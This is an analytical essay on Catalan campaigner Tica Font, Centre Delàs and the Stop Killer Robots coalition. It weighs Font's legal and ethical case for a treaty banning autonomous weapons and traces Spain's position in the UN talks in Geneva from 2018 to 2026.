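# Tica Font's campaign for a treaty banning killer robots

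## Tica Font, Centre Delàs and the Stop Killer Robots coalition

Tica Font (born 1956) is a Catalan specialist in defence economics and the arms trade who campaigns for an international treaty against autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human intervention. Campaigners call them killer robots. Font is president of the Centre Delàs d'Estudis per la Pau, a peace research centre in Barcelona that she helped to found. The centre belongs to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of about 300 civil society groups that has worked for a treaty since 2012. Governments have discussed these weapons at the United Nations in Geneva since 2014, but by the end of 2025 they had not begun to negotiate a treaty.

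### From military budgets to killer robots

Font studied physics at the University of Valencia and came to autonomous weapons through her work on military spending. *Malos augurios para la paz* (Íñiguez de Heredia, 2024), an interview for a Madrid journal of international relations, lists her earlier jobs as teaching outside the school system, tutoring for Spain's distance-learning university and working as an environmental technician for the provincial council of Barcelona. Font has also been president of the Catalan federation of peace NGOs.

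Font did her early writing on robotic weapons while she was director of the International Catalan Institute for Peace (ICIP), a post she held from 2009 to 2018. ICIP is a public body that the Catalan Parliament created by law in December 2007. Parliament elects seven of its ten board members, and the Catalan government appoints the other three. In its report on 2018, ICIP (2019) credited her with nine years as director. She probably left in April 2018, judging from ICIP's (2018) announcement of her successor, Kristian Herbolzheimer, who took over in mid-September.

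One such piece, Font (2014), in *Nuevas formas de guerra y de control de la población*, gives an economist's account of why these weapons were developed. After the Cold War, and again when the financial crisis cut defence budgets, ministries and arms makers wanted to keep their military superiority with fewer soldiers. They could do so by handing military tasks to private companies and by building robotic weapons to replace some troops and reduce the danger to the rest. By the time Font spoke to Íñiguez de Heredia, budgets were growing. She said money was going into larger purchases, more factory capacity and new military technology, including artificial intelligence, because the United States feared that China would overtake it. She has therefore attributed the development of these weapons to shrinking budgets and, ten years later, to growing ones. Both accounts can be true, but if they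 are, changing the budget alone is unlikely to stop the technology.

Most of her public argument is still about money. In *Tica Font*, a 2026 interview with the newspaper Ara Balears, she said that Spain's official defence budget had stood at 14 billion euros since 2023, while actual spending had reached 33 billion by the end of 2025 through changes to budget credits. She also said that the European Union's 27 members spend three times as much on defence as Russia, and asked whether Russia is really a threat. But she put the price of a German Leopard tank at 28 million euros and a Russian tank at 4 million, which weakens the comparison because it suggests that a euro buys much more in Russia.

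Centre Delàs began in 1999 inside the Catholic organisation Justícia i Pau (Justice and Peace), according to *Our members*, a directory kept by IANSA, an international network against small arms. It grew out of a campaign against the arms trade that had started in 1988, and it later became independent. The centre is named after Josep Manuel Delàs. The International Peace Bureau's *Centre d Estudis per la Pau J M Delàs* describes him as a reserve commander in the army and a member of the Democratic Military Union, an underground group of officers in the last years of the Franco dictatorship. He later chaired Justícia i Pau in Girona.

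The centre publishes research on military spending, military research and the arms industry, and uses it to try to mobilise the public. Arms exports are a typical subject. The centre worked with two other Catalan institutes on Escola de Cultura de Pau's *Arms trade, conflicts and human rights*, which traces the weapons that EU members exported in 2018 to 11 countries at war.

Killer robots fit into this programme as a product that governments pay to develop. In *Tica Font*, an interview with Xarxanet, a Catalan news site for non-profit organisations, Font pointed out that the EU budget now has a defence chapter, with one line to help states buy weapons and another to help companies develop military technology. Font (2025) writes in *Geopolítica del negocio de las armas* that weapons are not consumer goods and that the customers are states. If that is right, a treaty among states would apply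 directly to the buyers. Her description fits small drones less well, because armed groups can put them together from civilian parts.

Font told Xarxanet that she takes hope from the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons, which many middle-ranking countries supported although the nuclear powers and, as she put it, the Western states stayed out. (Austria and Ireland are Western states that did join.) In the first issue of ICIP's *Per la Pau / Peace in Progress* (2009), she had looked for loopholes in the new ban on cluster munitions, which are bombs and shells that scatter many smaller explosives. The nuclear ban is an encouraging precedent for getting a killer robots treaty adopted, but a much weaker one for changing what the most heavily armed states do, since none of the nuclear powers has given up its weapons because of it.

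### How the coalition arose

The campaign against killer robots began among academics. Rodríguez Álvarez (2022), in *La sociedad civil ante el desafío del armamento letal autónomo*, begins his history of it in 2007, when the computer scientist Noel Sharkey warned in *The Guardian* that robot wars were now a reality. Two years later Sharkey founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC) with Jürgen Altmann, Peter Asaro and Rob Sparrow. In its first public statement, ICRAC asked governments to discuss bans on armed autonomous systems and on putting nuclear weapons on any unmanned vehicle. In 2010 Philip Alston, the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, brought the subject to the United Nations.

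On 19 October 2012, representatives of seven non-governmental organisations (NGOs) met in New York and agreed to campaign together for a pre-emptive ban on developing, producing and using fully autonomous weapons. The next day, 40 NGO representatives who were in the city for an anniversary of the movement against landmines pledged to act as well. That November, Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic published *Losing Humanity*, a long report arguing for a ban. The campaign launched publicly in London in April 2013. *Campaign to Stop Killer Robots* (2013), an account on the robotics site Robohub, shows Sharkey at the launch beside Jody Williams, who had won the Nobel Peace Prize for her part in the campaign against landmines.

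Many of the organisers had come from the campaign to ban landmines, and its success gave them reason for confidence. According to Barcelona Metròpolis, the city council's magazine, that campaign looked doomed at first but won a global treaty within five years, against the wishes of the major powers. But landmine campaigners could show the victims of a weapon that had been maiming civilians for decades, while in 2012 the seven organisations were asking governments to give up weapons that most armies did not yet have.

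The coalition had more than 180 member organisations in 66 countries when Rodríguez Álvarez wrote in 2022. By the end of 2025 it had 301 in 76 countries, according to its *Annual Report 2025*. Nine members, including Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and ICRAC, form the steering committee that sets its strategy. In 2025 the coalition began operating as an independent association under Swiss law, with its secretariat in Geneva.

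The coalition's founders wanted a ban on autonomous weapons. According to its present mission statement, the coalition now seeks a treaty "to prohibit and regulate" them, which leaves room for a two-tier approach that bans some of these weapons and regulates the rest. Since 2025 its work has also covered software that helps soldiers choose targets, even where a person gives the final order.

Centre Delàs is one of the 301 members and has no seat on the steering committee. It was active in the campaign by March 2019, when it helped to present the campaign in Madrid, according to the programme in ICRAC's *Presentación de la Campaña Stop Killer Robots* (2019). That year Font, Rodríguez Álvarez and two colleagues wrote a report for the centre on armed and autonomous drones. Rodríguez Álvarez, a law lecturer at the Autonomous University of Barcelona and a member of ICRAC, was the campaign's coordinator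 in Spain, at least in 2022. He said the Spanish work would have been impossible without several groups, and he named Centre Delàs first. Font is prominent in the campaign and co-wrote some of its Spanish material, but she does not run it.

### What counts as an autonomous weapon

As Font described it in 2014, the American Reaper drone can take off, fly to an area, patrol it and land by itself, with up to six missiles on board. A soldier far away still watches the screen and decides whether to fire. The Reaper would become an autonomous weapon if engineers gave it software that compared the camera image with a stored profile, such as a pickup truck with a machine gun on the back, and launched a missile whenever the match was good enough. Someone would still choose the profile and send the drone out, but nobody would look at the particular truck before the missile hit it.

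Font separates autonomous weapons from automatic ones. An automatic weapon, she told Xarxanet, is "programmed like a washing machine" and runs through fixed steps, with little margin for error. In an autonomous weapon, the computer identifies the target, tracks it, assesses the situation and decides whether to fire, with wide discretion at each stage. Some real systems do not fit neatly into either category. Rodríguez Álvarez classes the American Patriot missile defence system as semi-autonomous, because people supervise it at key points. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, a Patriot battery identified a British fighter aircraft as a legitimate target and shot it down, killing both crew members. The system later made the same mistake with an American aircraft, killing its pilot. People were supervising it both times and trusted its judgement. He uses the case to illustrate automation bias,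 the tendency to accept what a computer suggests, which means that human supervision alone does not guarantee human control.

The number of autonomous weapon systems also depends on the definition. Rodríguez Álvarez cites a count of about 130 in the world in 2018, which he attributes to the International Committee of the Red Cross, and other counts of nearly 300. These totals include supervised systems such as the Patriot and the Reaper, so they do not measure how many weapons already attack without a human decision. Nicole van Rooijen, executive director of Stop Killer Robots, acknowledges in the coalition's annual report that there is still no agreed definition.

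### The legal principles

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons, but international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, binds anyone who uses one in a war. Font bases much of her case on three of this law's principles, which come up often in the debate.

A person who commits a war crime can be tried for it, and so can a commander who knew or should have known of subordinates' crimes and failed to prevent or punish them. For most war crimes, prosecutors must prove that a particular person acted with intent or knowledge. The state is separately liable for violations by its armed forces.

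The principle of **distinction** requires attackers to tell fighters from civilians, and military objectives from homes, schools and other civilian property, and to aim only at fighters and military objectives. Civilians lose this protection while they take a direct part in the fighting. Fighters who surrender or are too badly wounded to fight are also protected from attack. When in doubt, attackers must treat a person as a civilian.

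Under the rule of proportionality, an attack on a lawful target is still illegal if the attacker expects it to cause civilian harm that would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. The law sets no ratio of lives to advantage. Whoever plans or orders the attack must judge this in advance, using the information available to them.

### The Geneva forum and its consensus rule

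The diplomatic work has centred on the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 UN treaty with more than 120 member states. The convention is a framework, with the bans and restrictions in separate protocols, on incendiary weapons and landmines for example, and each state chooses which protocols to join. A 1995 protocol prohibits lasers designed to blind people permanently. Governments agreed on it before any army had used such lasers widely, which makes it a closer precedent than the treaty banning landmines for campaigners who want to stop a weapon early.

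The CCW's Group of Governmental Experts discusses what autonomous weapons are and what limits they need. The group is open to every member state, and its participants are mostly diplomats and military lawyers, though campaigners also attend and speak. More than 80 states attended a session in August 2019, according to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Se necesita un liderazgo decidido para prohibir los robots asesinos* (2019). In recent years the group has worked on a "rolling text", a draft of elements that a future agreement could contain. Before the draft can become a treaty, the member states must give the group, or another body, a mandate to negotiate.

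They take such decisions by consensus. The chair puts a proposal to the room and declares it adopted without a vote if no delegation objects. A single objection defeats the proposal, however many other delegations support it. The same rule covers the expert group's reports, so a reluctant state can also have a sentence weakened in return for not objecting. A government that wants no treaty therefore has a good reason to stay in the talks, because it would lose its veto if it left. Rodríguez Álvarez blamed the United States, Russia and China for a deadlock that had lasted almost two years by 2022.

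A serious argument for the rule is that it keeps the leading military powers in the negotiations. A treaty without them would not bind the armies best able to build these weapons. States that lose patience can negotiate elsewhere, as they did over landmines and cluster munitions, but they cannot make the objectors join the resulting treaty.

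## Font's case for a ban, 2014 to 2024

Font did not advocate a ban at first. In her winter 2014–15 essay for the Madrid foundation FUHEM, she complained that the outcry over American drone strikes had turned into a dispute about whether drones were legal, when the real issue was how governments used them, not the weapon itself. The United States was killing suspects without trial, sometimes in countries whose governments had not agreed to it, and she thought this looked more like a police operation ending in murder than an act of war. ICIP, the institute she directed, had taken a similar line in an editorial that February, proposing to restrict the use of drones for the time being without trying to abolish them.

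Those drones had a person at the controls. Font was stricter about lethal robots, which would select and attack targets without one, but her position was still conditional. She described three camps: people who trust science to make robots obey the law, more cautious people who want research to stop, and "the most radical", who want to prohibit research and production. She did not openly side with any of them. She thought it very unlikely that robots would ever comply with humanitarian law, and concluded that if they could not, they must be declared illegal.

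Font returned to the subject in the Centre Delàs drone report of 2019, *Nuevas armas contra la ética y las personas*, which she wrote with Rodríguez Álvarez, Xavi Mojal and Pere Brunet, a retired professor at the Polytechnic University of Catalonia. Brunet's *Componentes tecnológicos de la nueva militarización* (2022) cites it for the view that operators who watch through a distant camera have a weaker sense of the harm they do. Rodríguez Álvarez cites it on states' legal reviews of new weapons, which are hard to do well when nobody can trace how the software reached a decision. Font cites it for the point that autonomous weapons, unlike defensive systems, could operate outside narrow limits of place and time and adapt as conditions change.

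By January 2024, Font wanted a treaty. In *Inteligencia artificial y armas autónomas*, an article for FUHEM's journal *Papeles*, Font (2024) repeats her earlier condition that weapons that cannot meet the legal principles should be illegal. She then calls for a legally binding instrument to ban their development and use, which is close to the position she had once called the most radical. Her view of drones with a human operator has changed much less. She told Xarxanet that no one says there can't be armed drones, but that a person should always press the button.

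Much of Font's legal and moral argument in 2024 repeats her 2014 essay, including the list of people who might be blamed for a mistake. The main addition is a technical discussion of weapons whose software learns from data, whereas the 2014 essay was about robots that engineers program. This gives her a reason to think that the legal problem is inherent in the technology.

### Fixed rules and learned models

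Some weapons already fire without a human order. A missile defence system on a warship tracks incoming objects by radar and shoots at any that come within a set distance, because a person would react too slowly. Engineers wrote this rule, so if the system fails they can find the faulty setting and correct it. Font also classes sentry guns as automatic weapons. She says South Korea and Israel use these turrets along borders and on the wall between Israel and the Palestinians. The guns detect someone approaching, give a warning and fire if the person does not turn back. Their software usually distinguishes people from animals by preset rules about height, body shape or speed.

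A neural network does this work in an autonomous weapon, as Font defines it. Engineers train the network on a very large set of examples, adjusting hundreds of millions of numerical settings until most of its answers are right. They then install it in the weapon, where it classifies whatever the sensors pick up. When it makes a mistake, nobody can identify the setting responsible, which is why people call such systems black boxes. Font also holds that some error is intrinsic to the method. She compares it with machine translation, which is useful because somebody reads and corrects the result, whereas nobody does this for an autonomous weapon.

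Progress in AI could weaken the part of this argument about errors. Recognition software keeps improving, and soldiers make mistakes too, so a network's occasional failures are weak evidence for a ban without a comparison of the two error rates. Font gives no figures for either. A better reason for caution is that an error rate measured in tests holds only under similar conditions, and an enemy has good reason to create different ones.

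Fixed rules are also less safe than she suggests. A sentry gun could kill a farmer because his height and walking speed matched its rule for identifying targets and he did not understand the warning. Engineers might be able to explain exactly why the gun fired and correct the rule afterwards, but the rule would have worked as they wrote it.

### The shepherd and the fighter

Font divides an attack into five tasks and gives their English military names. The tasks are to *find* and list possible targets, *fix* on one, *track* it, decide to attack (*target*) and attack (*engage*). She regards fixing and targeting as critical. Soldiers do both with traditional weapons, but no person supervises any of the five tasks in an autonomous weapon.

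One of Font's own examples is not autonomous by this test. She describes loitering munitions, or "kamikaze drones", as autonomous weapons already in limited use. They circle over an area until a target appears, but she adds that a human operator stays involved throughout and decides on the attack. Brunet avoids this problem by classifying drones by what the operator does. A loitering drone may attack only when a person decides it should, propose a target that the operator has a limited time to accept or reject, or attack without the operator's approval.

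Font's example of a Pashtun shepherd with a Kalashnikov shows why the two critical tasks are hard. A drone's software, searching a hillside for Taliban fighters, might find four men with rifles, select the one who best matches a stored profile of an armed man, and track him along a path. It may have correctly recognized a man carrying a Kalashnikov, but he carries it to protect his sheep, so he is a civilian and attacking him would be illegal. On the next path, a Taliban member with the same kind of rifle is on his way to an ambush. To tell the two men apart, the software would need to determine what each is doing. It would also have to detect whether the fighter was wounded or trying to surrender.

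Font writes that judging intentions is difficult or impossible for a weapon, and she told Xarxanet that computers cannot read emotions "as of now". A sharper camera would not help much with this. Software with a month of footage of the valley might do better, because the footage would show the same man taking the same sheep uphill every morning. Her argument about distinction therefore rests partly on a technical limit that could change.

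Proportionality is a different kind of problem. If the fighter reaches a house with a family inside, software might estimate how many people an explosion would kill, but it would have no agreed scale for weighing those deaths against the military advantage. Font cites the legal scholar Markus Wagner, who argues that this judgement depends on the values of whoever makes it. An army could set a limit in advance, such as no attack that would probably kill more than two civilians. A person would then have made the judgement without knowing whether this fighter was about to kill twenty soldiers or was going home. More computing power would not supply a scale, and human commanders lack one too, although a court can ask them for their reasons.

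### Ronald Arkin's objection

Human soldiers also mistake civilians, such as shepherds, for combatants. Font does not name the defenders of autonomous weapons whose arguments she answers, but one of the best known is Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, whom ICIP's *Robots asesinos* had named in 2014. Arkin argues that a robot would not have to be perfect, only better at obeying the law than soldiers, who sometimes kill civilians out of fear, anger or revenge. He says a robot would not need to protect itself, so it could hold its fire until the situation was clear, and that it could process more information than a person under attack.

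Font accepts much of Arkin's argument. She agrees that robots would not rape or torture unless someone programmed them to. She also writes that humans are fallible and these machines are not, which contradicts her argument about intrinsic error. The American drone strikes she condemned in 2014 also support Arkin's side, because officials chose the victims and a soldier pressed the button, but this human control did not make the killings lawful.

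Font answers that emotions prevent killing as well as cause it. She imagines a child holding a gun. An autonomous weapon might fire, and the law might allow it. A soldier might think of his own child and try to capture this one instead. The example is a good one because in it the robot breaks no law, so better obedience to the law would not help. Engineers could write a rule against firing at children, and a robot could wait because it has no life to protect, but they could not write a rule for every situation that calls for mercy. Font offers no evidence from soldiers' behavior on whether mercy saves more people than fear and revenge kill.

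The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) has another reason to doubt the promise of cleaner wars. In today's most technologically advanced wars, it has seen widespread and indiscriminate devastation and no improvement for civilians. Yet people who promote new military technology usually say it will be more precise and more humane, according to the ICRC's June 2026 policy paper, *Una oportunidad única para prevenir el desarrollo de armas autónomas inaceptables*. The ICRC's observations are a reason to distrust Arkin's forecast, though they do not show how much of the damage came from autonomy.

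### Who answers for a mistake

Font asks who would be responsible if a drone killed a shepherd: the programmer, the manufacturer, the soldier in charge or the politician. She expects the soldier to be blamed first, but then to escape responsibility because he did not know whom the weapon would attack. Unless he was provably reckless, nobody would be held accountable for the death. A court could not punish the weapon either, and Font asked Xarxanet whether anyone proposed sending it to a recycling point.

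The usual reply is that commanders remain responsible. An officer chose to launch the drone over that valley with that profile, and if he knew that it often mistook shepherds for fighters, he cannot blame the software. That seems right for a careless officer, but less so for one who launches a weapon that his army has tested and approved, and that then fails in a way nobody foresaw. Prosecutors would struggle to prove intent or knowledge, as they would with a pilot who bombed a school because of bad intelligence. The gap is therefore not unique to autonomous weapons, although they could widen it. The state remains liable in both cases, so Font goes too far when she writes that victims lose their right to reparation.

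Better AI would make such accidents rarer, but it would not settle who should be responsible for them. New laws might settle that, for instance by making a named officer responsible for each use of an autonomous weapon. Font's argument about responsibility is therefore stronger than her argument about errors, but it supports strict regulation about as well as it supports a ban.

### Whether existing law is enough

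Font relies on two general rules of humanitarian law, which ban weapons that cause unnecessary suffering and weapons that are indiscriminate by nature. Opponents of a new treaty can reply that existing law covers autonomous weapons, since any that break these rules are already illegal. Her legal argument does not apply to an autonomous weapon that could comply, perhaps by attacking only warships far out at sea. Rodríguez Álvarez leaves some room for such cases when he writes that autonomous weapons cannot guarantee compliance with the law now or in the foreseeable future, except perhaps in some narrowly defined circumstances.

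Relying on general rules is a problem because each government judges its own weapons. Governments wrote specific treaties against chemical weapons and landmines even though the general rules already applied to them, and a ban on a named weapon is harder to dispute. The ICRC holds that humanitarian law clearly restricts autonomous weapons but does not supply all the answers. In *The Need for and Elements of a New Treaty on Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2020), Bonnie Docherty, a Harvard lecturer and Human Rights Watch researcher, also argues that a binding treaty is the best way to keep meaningful human control over the use of force. These are good reasons to want new law, but they don't settle how much it should prohibit.

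### Delegating the decision to kill

Font's most basic objection would apply even to a weapon that never made a mistake. She wrote in 2014 that humans must keep making decisions about life and death because freedom to decide is our most human characteristic, "even if we make the wrong decision". A robot will never identify with its victims, and she thinks that using one to kill makes war more inhuman.

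Better software would not resolve Font's objection to letting machines decide to kill. But if Arkin turned out to be right, and autonomous weapons killed fewer civilians than soldiers do, more civilians would die under a rule that only people may make that decision. Font's words suggest that she would accept some additional deaths, though she does not say how many. Readers who judge weapons by the number of people they kill will probably disagree with her, while those who think a person has a right not to die by a machine's calculation may find this argument sufficient without her others.

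Font also argues that leaders who send robots to war face less public resistance, and have less reason to look for a peaceful solution, because they do not have to write letters of condolence to soldiers' families. She calls this "low cost" war, ethically and politically as well as financially. Soldiers can fight in shifts, then go home to eat dinner and check their children's homework. Following the American writer P. W. Singer, she adds that physical distance can weaken their sense of responsibility.

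This argument is plausible for an intervention by a rich country against a weak enemy, which is the case Font had in mind in 2014. It fits the war in Ukraine poorly, where both armies use huge numbers of drones and still lose a great many soldiers. It would also support a ban on remotely flown drones, since the soldier who goes home for dinner is a drone operator. Font made the same argument about those drones ten years earlier without asking for a ban. Autonomy could make the problem worse by letting a few soldiers launch far more weapons than they could fly, but having a person press the button from thousands of kilometres away would not remove it.

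### What a ban would cover

Font defines autonomous weapons in two ways in her 2024 article. She first distinguishes them from automatic weapons by their software. An automatic weapon follows fixed rules, while an autonomous weapon uses a neural network that has learned from data. Later in the article, she defines an autonomous weapon by what it does, and includes any system that selects and attacks targets by itself. A sentry gun that fires by itself is automatic under the first definition but autonomous under the second.

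Stop Killer Robots' *Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025) uses only the second kind of definition. The coalition's criterion is that sensor processing, not a person, determines exactly what the weapon attacks, and when and where. Font's co-author Brunet also weakens the link with machine learning. He notes that sentry guns can fire with or without supervision, and that most but not all autonomous armed drones rely on AI.

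The difference would matter in a treaty. A ban written around neural networks would not cover a turret that shoots anyone of a certain height who crosses a line, and a manufacturer could avoid the ban by going back to handwritten rules. Crude weapons can also be the most indiscriminate. In June 2026, France 24's *'Civilians will be put in harm's way'* reported that, according to a senior figure in the Ukrainian defence industry, a test two years earlier had involved fully autonomous drones set to destroy anything in a given area, with confirmed casualties. Such a drone does not need a learned model of who is a fighter.

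The coalition and the ICRC both start from the broad definition and favour a two-tier approach, prohibiting some autonomous weapons and regulating the rest. Stop Killer Robots' *Our policies* would prohibit weapons that people cannot meaningfully control, such as those whose area or time of operation nobody can limit, and all autonomous weapons that target people, even under human control, because they reduce people to objects. The ICRC would prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people, and limit the others by type of target, area, duration, situation and scale. It states that the aim is not to ban all autonomous weapons.

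| Weapon | Full ban on Font's technical definition | Two-tier approach |
|---|---|---|
| Armed drone whose operator decides to fire | Not covered | Not covered |
| Missile defence with fixed rules | Not covered | Allowed within limits |
| Sentry gun with fixed rules that fires at people by itself | Not covered | Banned |
| Drone with a learned model that hunts people | Banned | Banned |
| Drone with a learned model that attacks only radar stations, in a set area and for a set time | Banned | Allowed within limits, if predictable enough |

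The Stop Killer Robots coalition had held its position since at least 2021, when its guide for policymakers, *Stopping Killer Robots*, recommended prohibiting uncontrollable systems and systems that target people as part of a wider treaty. In early 2024 Font was therefore asking for a fuller ban than her own coalition was, but on a narrower class of weapons.

Rodríguez Álvarez warned in 2022 that the deadlock among governments might tempt campaigners to settle for tactical and operational rules, which would amount to accepting that these weapons exist. This risk is a reason to hold out for the full ban, since armies could treat a list of permitted uses as approval. But Font's best examples, the shepherd and the armed child, involve people as targets, and the two-tier approach would ban autonomous weapons that target people, whatever software they use. Her case for banning a drone that attacks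 only radar stations is much weaker.

Either treaty would be hard to verify. Brunet points out that the Israeli Harop drone can operate under remote control or autonomously, depending on which software its users activate. An inspector who looked only at the aircraft could not tell which mode an army planned to use.

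## Pressure on Spain's government and the Catalan Parliament since 2019

On the evening of 11 March 2019, five organisations presented the Stop Killer Robots campaign at the Círculo de Bellas Artes, an arts centre in Madrid. They were ICRAC, Centre Delàs, the Catalan peace foundation FundiPau, and CEIPAZ and DEMOSPAZ, two Madrid institutes that work on peace research and education. Rodríguez Álvarez and Roser Martínez Quirante opened with their book on autonomous weapons and the United Nations. The five groups then had an hour to present the campaign, followed by an open discussion. The programme lists no speaker for Centre Delàs, so Font may or may not have spoken.

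The organisers wanted to ban every weapon that lacks meaningful human control over choosing and attacking targets. In the programme, ICRAC suggests doing this through an international treaty and national laws. The organisers feared an arms race in which one country's deployment would push others to give up their restraint. They named the United States, China, Israel, South Korea, Russia and the United Kingdom as moving towards these weapons. Spain could have passed a national law without waiting for these countries, but it would have had little effect on them. The campaign's later work in Spain focused on the position Spanish diplomats take at the United Nations.

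### Lectures, politicians and an ambassador

Rodríguez Álvarez says that work consists of talks, seminars and university classes, many reports, videos and infographics, and contacts with political parties. Centre Delàs keeps some of the material on its website. Font told Xarxanet that the centre concentrates on law and computer engineering faculties. It sometimes holds sessions with members of the parliamentary defence committee, and it tries to stay in touch with the Spanish ambassador who handles the issue, to show the government that there is opposition to these weapons in Spanish society. Neither campaigner names a politician they met or a decision that followed.

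The best-documented result is that other groups joined. Gernika Gogoratuz, a peace research centre in the Basque town that German and Italian aircraft bombed in 1937, helps to run a yearly antimilitarist conference, and the 2020 edition was about banning autonomous weapons. Alberdi Bidaguren and Oianguren Idigoras (2021), in *Paradigmas de la seguridad y prohibición de armas nucleares y autónomas*, write that they joined the campaign after getting to know it at first hand. They also accuse the Basque authorities of subsidising arms companies, some of which appear to be working on military AI. (The Basque government's development agency helped to pay for their book.)

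Academics from the Barcelona law faculty where Rodríguez Álvarez teaches also went to Geneva to take part in the expert group's session of 2 to 6 March 2026, according to Universitat Autònoma de Barcelona's *The Faculty of Law participates in the CCW GGE sessions in Geneva* (2026).

### Whether governments follow the polls

Font does not expect ministers to act on legal and moral arguments alone. She told Xarxanet that all governments respond to opinion polls, and that a government has no reason to oppose killer robots if its population does not. The public therefore has to care first, and "until people are scandalized by something, that thing doesn't exist", she said. She thinks the public does not care yet, and said that young people in particular are fascinated by technology.

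The polling company Ipsos surveyed 20,505 adults online in 28 countries between November 2020 and January 2021 for Human Rights Watch and the campaign. According to Ipsos' *Global Survey Highlights Continued Opposition to Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2021), an average of 61% opposed using autonomous weapons in war, 21% supported it and 17% had no opinion. In Spain, 66% were opposed (Human Rights Watch, 2021).

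Font could still be right about public awareness despite this result. The questionnaire explained how autonomous weapons differ from today's drones before asking what people thought of them, so someone who had never heard of the subject could answer. The result is good evidence of what Spaniards think when a pollster raises the matter, but it gives little reason to think they would change their vote over it.

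Rodríguez Álvarez is more hopeful, and treats the surveys as a sign that the campaign's events and the press coverage had spread knowledge of the problem. The dates give little support to this for Spain, because the rise in opposition came before the Madrid presentation. Average opposition across the countries surveyed rose from 56% in January 2017 to 61% in December 2018, according to Ipsos' *Six in Ten (61%) Respondents Across 26 Countries Oppose the Use of* (2019), and it was still 61% two years later.

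Government positions have not closely matched these polls either. In the 2020–21 survey, 73% of respondents in Turkey opposed autonomous weapons, compared with only 47% in France. Yet Turkey abstained when the UN General Assembly voted on the weapons in 2023, while France voted in favour and later declared itself ready to negotiate. Stop Killer Robots pointed out that majorities were also opposed in Russia, Britain, the United States, China and Israel, the countries it considered most active in developing the technology. Font could reply that people in these majorities don't feel strongly enough to worry any government. That is plausible, but it makes her theory hard to test until autonomous weapons become an election issue somewhere.

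### Spain's position from 2018 to 2026

Spain attended all the CCW's meetings on autonomous weapons from 2014 to 2019. In 2018 it said it had no lethal autonomous weapons and "does not intend to develop or acquire them in the future". It supported a proposal to begin multilateral negotiations but not a ban, saying instead that humanitarian law requires "sufficient human control" in all weapons systems. This account comes from *The Expansion of the Debate on the Regulation of Autonomous Weapons* (Rodriguez and Martins, 2023), a brief for the InterAgency Institute, a research group that works with the coalition.

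The 2018 statement came before the Madrid presentation, so the presentation cannot explain it. The statement only expressed an intention, which a later government could drop without changing any law. It was also true only under a narrow definition of these weapons, because the Spanish army operates Patriot batteries, which some counts of autonomous weapons include.

It is less clear how much Spain wanted new law at that time. When Human Rights Watch presented an October 2019 poll in ten European countries, including Spain, it said none of their governments was then working for new international law on the subject. Both accounts could be right if Spain was willing to negotiate but would have settled for something weaker than a treaty.

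Spain's next two steps committed it to little. In October 2022, Spain and Britain were among 70 states that signed a joint statement on autonomous weapons at the UN General Assembly. On 22 December 2023, Spain voted for the assembly's first resolution on the subject, which passed by 152 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions. The United States also voted yes (UN General Assembly, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems*, 2023), so a government could support the resolution without wanting a treaty.

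Spain went further in September 2025, when it joined 38 other CCW members and three observer states in telling the expert group that they were ready to move towards negotiations on the basis of the rolling text. Brazil's *Joint statement to the September 2025 session of the CCW GGE LAWS* (2025) also describes the text's two-tier approach as widely supported. Spain's government had backed no ban in 2018 but was now willing to negotiate from a draft that would prohibit some autonomous weapons. However, the statement refers only to "an instrument" and does not say it must be legally binding.

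The list of signatories was also better than Font had expected. In an interview online by May 2024, she had told Xarxanet that none of the industrialised countries developing this technology, among which she included all the Western ones, favoured limits on it. But France, Germany, Italy and Sweden signed alongside Spain. Stop Killer Robots' *Will states take the next step in 2026?* (2025) reports that four more states joined in November 2025, bringing the group to 46.

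Spain was not among the 21 states that introduced a new General Assembly resolution in October 2025 (UN General Assembly, *Sistemas de armas autónomos letales*, 2025). The resolution called on CCW members to complete the draft "with a view to future negotiation" (Stop Killer Robots, 2025). Spain's absence is weak evidence of reluctance, because France and Germany, which had signed the statement the month before, were not on the list either.

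In November 2026, halfway through a CCW review conference, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of a legally binding instrument (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). It is unclear whether Spain was one of them. Its signature in 2025 makes this likely, but that showed readiness to negotiate an instrument, which is not quite the same as wanting a binding one. The conference ended without a mandate to negotiate, and talks will continue until 2028 (Stanciuc, 2026, *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*).

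Campaigners can claim some credit for the draft that Spain endorsed. The 42 states said it had benefited from the expert insights of the ICRC and non-governmental organisations. They named no organisation other than the ICRC, so the credit belongs collectively to the people who worked on the text in Geneva rather than to Font or Centre Delàs in particular.

Spain's signature is much harder to credit to the Spanish campaign. Sixteen NATO members signed the statement. (*UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree*, a complaint by the British disarmament group Article 36 about its own government, counts 14.) Because so many allies signed on the same day, diplomacy among them is a more likely cause than lectures in Spanish universities. Meetings with the ambassador could still have made the decision easier, but showing that they did would require something like an official's account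 of why the government changed its position.

### Why Spain prefers regulation

In a 2025 submission to the United Nations on military AI in general, the Spanish government said that AI would make operational decisions faster, more precise and more effective, reduce the risk to troops and help to protect civilians. It also said that people would stay in control and that Spain would not delegate responsibility to machines. The lower risk to troops worries Font, as she explains in her argument about "low cost" war, but it gives a defence minister who has to deploy soldiers a strong reason to buy the technology.

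Some of the military need for autonomous weapons is hard to dispute. A ban on every weapon that selects and attacks targets by itself would prohibit warships' automatic missile defences, which even the coalition would allow within limits. The coalition's remaining disagreement with Spain is probably about weapons that target people, because "sufficient human control" could be read as allowing some of them.

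Spain also has to fight alongside its NATO allies. If it banned a class of weapons they used, it might have to stay out of some joint operations or negotiate exceptions. Spain has accepted this drawback before, when it joined the treaties against landmines and cluster munitions although the United States stayed outside both. Landmines resemble killer robots because a mine also kills without anyone deciding to kill that particular person. For this reason, Flores Giménez calls mines rudimentary autonomous weapons in *La necesidad de prohibir (o, al menos, regular) los robots asesinos*.

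The treaty banning nuclear weapons is a less encouraging precedent. Spain had not joined it by October 2021, when Gernika Gogoratuz was supporting a campaign to persuade the government to do so. Nuclear weapons are central to NATO's strategy in a way that landmines never were. If autonomous weapons become equally important to the alliance, Spain will find it much harder to accept a ban that the United States rejects. This is an argument for negotiating a treaty before that happens.

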